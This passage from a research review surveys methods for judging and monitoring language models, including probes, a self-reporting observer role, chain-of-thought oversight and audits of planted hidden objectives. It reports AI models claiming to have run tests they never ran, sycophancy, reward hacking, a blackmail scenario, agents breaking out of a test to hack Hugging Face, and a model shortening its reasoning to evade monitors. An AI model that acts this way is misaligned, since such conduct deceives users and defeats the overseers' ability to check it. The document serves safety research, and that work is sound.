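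The averaged vectors have much the same effect as a rule that Llama always votes for GPT-3.5. That rule would change every biased vote and every correct vote for Llama, but no correct vote for GPT-3.5, and it requires no activations. The vectors evidently reduce Llama's votes for itself whether or not those votes are deserved.

Fine-tuning did better in this respect, but the researchers used all the examples in the three groups for training, so the results may be too favourable. A prompt that warned Llama about self-preference corrected none of the biased votes. The paper's figures for that prompt's effect on correct votes seem to count votes that stayed the same, so they are hard to compare with the other figures.

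Another problem is that people sided with Llama on most of the votes labeled "biased." When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check the three models' decisions, people agreed with the three models on 90.5% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5 and 84.7% of the correct votes for Llama, but on only 43.8% of the biased votes. If the vector changed 97% of the biased votes regardless of who was right, Llama's agreement with people on them would fall from about 56% to 44%. A later control by Roytburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, raises the possibility that Llama was simply unsure in such cases.

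### When to look inside a judge

A designer can decide whether a probe is worth training without access to the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest computing the surface-confound score on a labelled sample and, if it is below about 0.75, averaging the verdicts over both orders. They derived this threshold from their eight benchmarks and recommend rechecking it on new ones. Above the threshold, the designer should also compare the probe with the length rule, which did better than both probes on RewardBench 2 but worse than the activation probe on LLMBar.

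A probe helps most when the judge's errors follow a pattern that can be learned from labels but that nobody can state as a simple rule. The 68.6% on LLMBar after removing surface features is the best evidence in these studies that such patterns exist. Fine-tuning can also exploit them, and LoRA did so better than the probe when both had the same number of labels. A probe is still a good option when the designer can't afford to train the judge or doesn't want to risk damaging its other abilities.

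Probes can also help choose which verdicts to send to people for review. On LLMBar, the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so keeping only their most confident verdicts would have kept many of the wrong ones. The probe's confidence was a much better guide there, and a somewhat better one on RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the judges' own confidence worked slightly better, which is the same pattern as for accuracy.

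The case for steering as a remedy is currently weaker. Steering can undo about half of a known bias in answers already known to be affected, but for many such biases a designer can delete the cue instead. Where deletion is impossible, as with self-preference, a designer needs reliable human labels to count both the wrong verdicts that steering corrects and the correct ones it makes wrong.

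## Does a judge do better with access to the judged model's internals?

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a study from the AI research lab Transluce, gives an example of a chatbot reporting results from a test it never ran. A user asks Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which of two compilers, GCC or Clang, produces faster programs for a recursive calculation, and requests specific benchmarks. The model replies that it ran a test, reports 0.23 seconds for GCC and 0.18 for Clang, and concludes that Clang's program was about 20% faster.

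The text shows that the chatbot claimed to have run a test, but not whether it did. A judge that also knows from the setup that the chatbot had no way to run code can work out that the claim is false without looking inside the model.

In other cases from the same study, a judge can learn much less from the text. In one, a user quotes someone who doesn't tip when picking up food, says that this person is in the wrong, and asks whether the chatbot agrees. The chatbot gives a one-word answer that it does. When the researchers left out the user's opinion, the chatbot sided with the non-tipper in 14 of 15 samples. With the opinion included, it sided with the user in 4 of 5. A judge can't tell from the one-word answer that the opinion made the difference. It could find out by asking the question again without the opinion, which is how the researchers labelled these cases. It could also use evidence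 from the computation behind the answer, but this helps only if the evidence distinguishes cases that look alike in the text.

### Training a model to report on itself

The Transluce researchers trained the judged model to act as its own judge. In a chatbot's input, markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The researchers added a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Someone can ask the observer what the assistant will do in its next reply or what it did in an earlier one. The assistant never receives these questions or the answers.

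The observer shares its weights with the assistant, so when it processes the conversation to answer a question, its attention heads can use almost the same activations the assistant had when it wrote the reply. An outside monitor has only the text and computes its own activations from it. In the main tests, the observer's activations match the assistant's closely but not exactly, because the transcripts came from Qwen before observer training adjusted its weights.

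In the first of two training stages, the observer learned from about 45,000 worked examples. Half asked for predictions, such as the opening phrase of the assistant's solution to a maths problem about rowing boats. For the other half, the researchers had told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and the observer answered questions about the reply without access to that instruction.

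In the second stage, the observer could reason before answering, and the researchers rewarded predictions that they could check. Some were multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply. Others asked how an edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. If the observer predicts that a behaviour will occur with frequency p, and it occurs with frequency y in new samples, the reward is

1 − (p − y)².

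If the behaviour occurs in 2 of 10 samples and the observer predicted 50%, the reward is about 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. During both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant role to keep answering as the original model did.

### How the observer compares with other judges

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that its training had not specifically covered:

| Test | What the judge has to detect | Cases | Observer's AUROC |
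|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The assistant changed its moral verdict to match the user's | 1,500 | 0.863 |
| Lies under pressure | The assistant changed its answer because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | A coding agent is trying to pass its tests by cheating | 40 | 0.985 |
| WeirdChat | The assistant falsely claims to have run code or to be human | 400 | 0.984 |
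| Value leakage | Irrelevant stakes would shift the assistant's estimate of a number | 262 | 0.890 |

In one value-leakage case, the assistant estimated that the world's giraffes have 175,500,000 black spots in total. The observer had to predict what would happen if the user had mentioned a bet in which a higher estimate sends money to a bad cause. The correct answer was that the estimates would fall.

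These are the averages over the five tests for the observer and the other methods:

| Method | What the judge works from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The conversation, on nearly the assistant's own weights | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training without a separate role | The same | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | The same | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model | The transcript | 0.828 |
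| Activation oracle | The assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | The conversation, on its own weights | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | The transcript | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | The transcript | 0.647 |

The reward-hacking score comes from only 20 cheating and 20 legitimate actions, so a single badly ranked action could have changed it by up to 0.05.

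The observer's lead over honesty training also depends heavily on one test, value leakage. Honesty training averaged 0.884 with a prompt designed for it. It beat the observer on sycophancy and on lies under pressure, and matched it on WeirdChat. Excluding the value leakage test, both methods average about 0.91.

All these scores come from the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible answers when it has to reply immediately. When the judges reasoned first and then stated a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822, so the observer's advantage over a strong transcript monitor depends on how one reads out its verdict. The second training stage had raised the observer's score in the reason-first format from 0.719, but not to the level of its immediate answers. The researchers suspect that a stated figure such as "20%" loses information because it is too coarse.

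### Shared weights or better training?

The results for the two outside models suggest that access to the assistant's computation matters a great deal. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are larger than Qwen and learned from the same examples about Qwen's behaviour, yet they scored more than 0.2 below the observer. The study presents this as evidence of "privileged access".

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. On WeirdChat, where the transcript usually reveals the lie, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without any of this training, slightly more than the observer. The trained Inkling model scored at most 0.627 on the same test, and Nemotron at most 0.599. These models did poorly on a task that requires no access to Qwen's internals, so the training may have suited them badly or even harmed them. Inkling's detailed results also average at most 0.663, although the main text reports 0.684.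 On lies under pressure, one version of Inkling outscored the observer, with 0.851.

GLM-5.3 is a more useful comparison for a designer choosing a judge. The observer beat it by 0.079 on average, but GLM-5.3 had no special training. Successfully training GLM-5.3 on the observer's data would show how much of that lead comes from the shared weights.

The activation oracle is evidence that access to a model's internals is not enough. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the assistant's activations into the oracle at placeholder positions, where text would normally go, and ask a question in plain English. The oracle in this study received activations from every layer but still did worse than GLM-5.3, which read only the transcript. The oracle scored 0.858 on false claims to have run code.

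The oracle did much better at predicting replies the assistant had not yet written. On 489 multiple-choice questions about an upcoming reply, such as whether a joke would begin with a greeting, the oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle's training had included predicting replies, which must have helped. Still, the assistant's activations seem to contain information about its upcoming reply that an outside reader of the prompt lacks, though much of that information is in the text once the reply is written.

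The untrained assistant had the same access to its own computation as the observer, but it scored only 0.776 when asked directly. In one case, it repeated its false claim to have run code. Training that rewarded accuracy about its own behaviour improved its reports. When asked directly, the newly trained assistant scored 0.892, almost the same as the observer's 0.899 on the new transcripts. The training also made the assistant easier for other judges to monitor, and GLM-5.3's score rose slightly, to 0.848. The researchers don't know why.

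The study tested only one judged model, and that model's transcripts contained written reasoning only in the reward-hacking cases. The study therefore doesn't show whether an observer would add anything to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It also didn't test models deliberately trained to have hidden goals.

### Probes that flag invented facts

Probes make simpler use of a model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. For each token, the basic probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model and converts it into the probability that the token belongs to an invented fact. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web for each fact in thousands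 of long answers.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also fine-tuned the model with LoRA reached 0.90. The researchers compared the probes with semantic entropy, which needs only the model's outputs. It samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of guessing. It scored 0.71 and takes far more computation than a probe.

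Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination. The models' judgments scored only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning them to answer the question barely helped. The Transluce study had more success training a model to report on itself, but its tests concerned the model's behaviour, not facts about the world.

An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When set to wrongly flag 10% of true facts, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 true facts and 10 invented ones, it would flag about 7 of the invented facts and 4 of the true ones. The labels are uncertain too. When the researchers planted errors in accurate text, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged facts.

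The researchers also ran each model's answers through the other models and applied probes to the reading model's activations. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with probes on the model that wrote the answer. The probes therefore mostly detect something another model can recognise from the text, rather than a sign of guessing found only in the writing model's activations. A designer could attach such a probe to an open-weight judge and use it on answers from a model whose internals are inaccessible. Probes on larger models did better, whichever model wrote the answer.

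For invented facts, then, the main benefit of access to the judged model is speed. The model's activations already exist when it writes a token, so the probe can stop an answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on short factual questions, replacing an answer with "I don't know" when the probe's score became too high. The share of questions the model answered fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 28% to 50%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider that loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

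### Using probes as a reward

Probes can also replace the reward model in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used them this way to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. Two probes find factual claims in the model's answer and estimate which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each doubtful claim, and further probes score how well it did. The reward combines this score with the original model's written ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, so they use the internals of an earlier version of the judged model.

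The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training accounted for 10 percentage points of this reduction, and the corrections themselves for another 13. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no further training, had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so more than half of the improvement did not require using the probes as a reward.

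Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes still depended on Gemini because they were trained on its labels.

The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgments. For each false claim, they generated 256 possible corrections or retractions and selected one either by the probes' scores or by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. Selecting by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Part of the difference may be due to ties, since a ten-point scale gives many of the 256 candidates the same rating. Still, the result fits Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that verdicts based on a model's activations can be better than the ones it writes.

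Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini regularly accepts some type of false claim, the probes could have learned to do the same, and the evaluation would not reveal the mistake. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. Training a model against a signal from its internals can also make that signal less informative, and the Transluce researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

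### Screening requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. These probes use Gemini's activations to classify the user's prompt, so they don't judge Gemini's answers, but they are still the best evidence here of what resources a probe requires and how it fails at scale.

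Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If an attacker hides a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt, and the probe gives each token of the request a score of 10 and every other token 0, the average is about 0.001 and the probe misses the attack. In the researchers' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The version they selected, which takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest one, missed 3%.

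The selected probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the request. This rate combines the results of nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash because Gemini already computes the activations the probe uses.

The totals are similar, but the results differ widely by type of attack. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%. In a collection of known tricks for getting round safeguards, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%.

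The researchers got the lowest error rate by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. With Flash handling only 8% of requests, this combination made fewer errors than either judge alone, although these estimates are very uncertain. A company that monitors every conversation may find the combination more useful than a better judge it can't afford to run each time.

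### Written reasoning as partial access

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can show a judge steps that the final answer omits. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: activations, the raw reasoning, the provider's summary of the reasoning, and an explanation written for the user. Each step away from the activations can remove information or add distortions. For example, a summary may leave out the model's expressions of doubt.

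They also distinguish whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer from whether a judge can use that reasoning to detect errors.

In the first experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, DeepSeek claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The claim was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. All three judges accepted it, so access to the reasoning did not help them when they couldn't tell whether it was sound.

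Activations added little in this experiment either. Probes on DeepSeek's activations detected whether its reasoning contained a particular step, such as tracing how data move through the program, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98. Classifiers given only the text did about as well.

In a second experiment, models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to authority. A judge with access to the models' written reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. To show that written reasoning helps a judge, researchers need to test the same judge without it.

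Reading models' reasoning has helped in real investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an independent investigation. He wrote that it would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

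A model's chain of thought is becoming weaker evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety documentation reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. In one evaluation, Astra wrote shorter reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether models could alter their reasoning on instruction. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, only commands to its tools.

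A model may be able to alter its reasoning without using that ability to deceive. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Astra could not yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems, according to Bensinger (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

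A judge can still check a model's actions when the model's reasoning is missing, since a command to attack another company's server is suspicious without any explanation. Activations would be most useful when the reasoning is missing and the actions look innocent. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative, according to Financial Express.

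## What does interpretability now reveal about how models fail?

To monitor a model through its activations, a developer needs some idea of what a failure looks like inside the model. Interpretability should at least be able to explain a failure that someone has already seen. Finding a failure that nobody has seen is harder, and ruling out a particular flaw is harder still.

Most of this research is about general chatbots, so it applies most directly to the models being judged. But prompted judges are usually the same chatbots with different instructions, so they may well fail in the same ways.

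### Why a model invents an answer

Kalai and colleagues explained why training leads models to guess instead of admitting ignorance, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Single neurons in a transformer usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "unfamiliar name". The researchers then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, showing which features raise or lower others in the steps leading to the next word.

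The substitute only approximates the original model, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original model.

They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku doesn't know the name, and it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The graphs suggest the following mechanism:

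1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model's default is to decline.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh them.
4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model names his sport.

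The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes produced expressions of doubt such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper. When the researchers boosted those features, it invented one.

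Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Do I Know This Entity?* They used sparse autoencoders to identify directions in a model's activations that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about.

A designer can turn this explanation into test questions by pairing well-known people with obscure facts about them. The explanation may also apply to a judge that checks whether citations are genuine, since a famous author's name could make an invented paper look familiar. Lindsey and colleagues didn't study judges, but a designer could test this without access to the judge's internals by attaching invented titles to famous and obscure names.

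The account is incomplete even for Haiku. Boosting the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked needed much stronger activations than the features normally have. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

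### When a model recognises a test

Some failures stay hidden because the model recognises that someone is testing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined such a case in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens, which simply skips the remaining layers. The Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers usually do:

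J = average of (change in the final vector / change in the middle vector)

The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on later tokens. J has one entry for each pair made up of a number in the middle vector and a number in the final vector. If raising the first number by 0.1 raises the second by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the entry is the average of 3 and 1, or 2. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by J and then applying the final step gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model write, either immediately or later, though it may never write them in the conversation at hand.

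In the researchers' scenario, Sonnet was an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed "leverage" while Sonnet was reading about the affair, before it had written anything. Early in the prompt, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs.

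The researchers then deleted the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark" from Sonnet's activations. Sonnet then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

By ordinary statistics, zero attempts in 180 runs would put the true rate below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to situations the model treats the same way as the one tested, a limitation that Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes.

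Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned in most runs that it recognised the test, so the lens wasn't needed to discover this. Access to the internals was useful for removing the recognition and testing how Sonnet behaved without it, though a more realistic scenario might have achieved the same without that access. The edit may also have had side effects, so the 7% rate may differ from the rate in actual use. Sonnet still refused in most of the edited runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

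### Finding planted flaws

To test whether a tool can find unknown failures, researchers need models with flaws that they know about but the auditors don't. They usually train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic planted in a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models by exploiting their biases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams uncovered it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The study therefore doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, as opposed to access to the data.

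Lindsey and colleagues found traces of the flaw in the model's activations. Features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user, even where none of the biases was relevant. One bias was toward chocolate in recipes. The model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, but "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed the bias features. The model had learned to exploit the reward model that judged it, so a developer who found these features would have good reason to distrust the reward model's high scores.

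Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigates 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing programs that pass their tests by cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions.

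The agent could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one additional tool. At the end of an investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool in addition to chatting | Needs internals? | Success rate |
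|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of many of the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model generated a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because they often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent followed these false leads.

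Internal tools helped on only one of the four kinds of model, those that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five internal tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On both kinds of model with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

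Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where the planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI. On one version of the model, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With sparse autoencoders, it found features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the tools that don't require access to the model's internals led to 15 each.

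A tool can also reveal the right clue without helping the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have made better use of such clues.

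The best outside tool, which has a model continue raw text, may owe part of its success to how researchers planted the flaws. A model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. Investigations using this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models to audit, but the tool helped little on models trained on conversations. Internal tools also depend on training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way developers train a model with a planted flaw strongly affects how interpretable it is. Planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to failures that arise by accident.

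### Failures that nobody planted

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Before releasing the model, Anthropic investigated this with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

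The descriptions suggested that Opus was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One of the questions mentioned vodka, but Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The failure was real, and Anthropic could confirm and correct its cause.

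However, the cause was not hard to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the explanation, and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty data within its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. On each of three other cases from the paper about the autoencoder, both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is usually in telling which of several plausible causes is right.

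They built a large test of that ability from failures in real conversations. In one example, the chatbot Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

The result of randomNum(10, 2) lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' AI investigator renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30. The original names had evidently caused the mistake.

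The investigator used only the model's inputs and outputs. It flagged surprising behaviour, edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and counted how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. An investigation cost about one to two dollars. A designer could test a judge the same way, by editing an answer and checking how the score changes.

To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The predicting model either read only the conversation or could also consult one of three tools up to five times. All three tools had helped auditors find planted flaws in earlier work. These are the AUROCs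 for 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result is more credible because three of the four researchers had helped develop the natural language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want it to fail. They had also tried to improve the tools' results by varying the prompts and allowing more queries.

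The tools' output rarely connected a cause with its effect. In the 479 examined cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the connection in only three. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

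In one case, a user asked Gemma about the goals of streamers on the video platform Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated setting where it was the default value. Without the tool, Opus noticed this and correctly predicted the effect of editing that setting. With the tool, Opus wrongly predicted that the edit would change nothing, because xQc is a famous streamer and the tool's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers.

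Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because their cause isn't in the prompt. A model trained to keep a secret word has that word in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so the word stands out. When something in the prompt causes a failure, a tool that detects the cause adds little to what a reader can already see.

The experiment doesn't show that all internal access is useless. It excluded steering and activation patching because intervening on the model would come close to running the edit instead of predicting its result. It also didn't test attribution graphs, which do trace how one feature influences another. Some edits may be unpredictable by any method, so nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect tool could score.

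The study also weakens the evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. The Transluce observer had predicted its own model's behaviour much better than two outside models trained on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why other researchers found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task.

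### Descriptions that are partly invented

A probe returns a number, while a natural language autoencoder returns fluent English, which is easier to read and easier to believe. The training method does not ensure that the English is true. It rewards a description if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / variance of the activations).

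If the variance is 1.0 and the average squared error is 0.3, the descriptions explain 70% of the variation. The autoencoders in the study explained 60–80%.

A false description can score well by this measure. For example, the tool might claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The king's name probably helps the second model rebuild an activation that represents the dynasty, so training does little to remove the false claim. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of verifiably false claims does not fall as training continues, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative.

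*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment with a similar tool, in which descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying those same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation and still leave out information about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users of the tool to trust themes more than details, because false claims usually fit the general theme of the text, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true. They also check important findings by other methods, as they did when they found the faulty training data. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that the training signal still centres on rebuilding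 individual activations, so reducing false claims may require a better signal.

A related problem is that activation oracles don't indicate how likely their answers are to be correct. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating this on models that had learned a secret word. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the most accurate answers and the most useful confidence estimates. An auditor looking for a flaw nobody has thought of can't use this method, because they have no list of candidates to score.

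Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of their leading developers too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, on unfamiliar kinds of data, probes built on sparse autoencoder features recognised harmful requests less reliably than ordinary probes. The team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Later that year, it argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a practical problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with checkable answers. The probes that Google uses to screen requests to Gemini fit this approach.

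Ordinary probes are a good choice when a developer has labelled examples of the failure. Some other tools do worse than probes on known failures but were supposed to help with unknown ones. So far, the evidence that they do comes mostly from tests on flaws that researchers planted.

### Ruling a flaw out

The reassurance we can take from an audit that finds nothing wrong inside a model depends mainly on how often the audit would miss a real flaw.

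Suppose that 10% of models have some hidden flaw, and that an audit finds it as often as the internal tools did in their best setting on AuditBench, 46.9% of the time. The audit would miss 53.1% of flaws. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has the flaw after a clean audit is

(0.10 × 0.531) / (0.10 × 0.531 + 0.90) = 5.6%.

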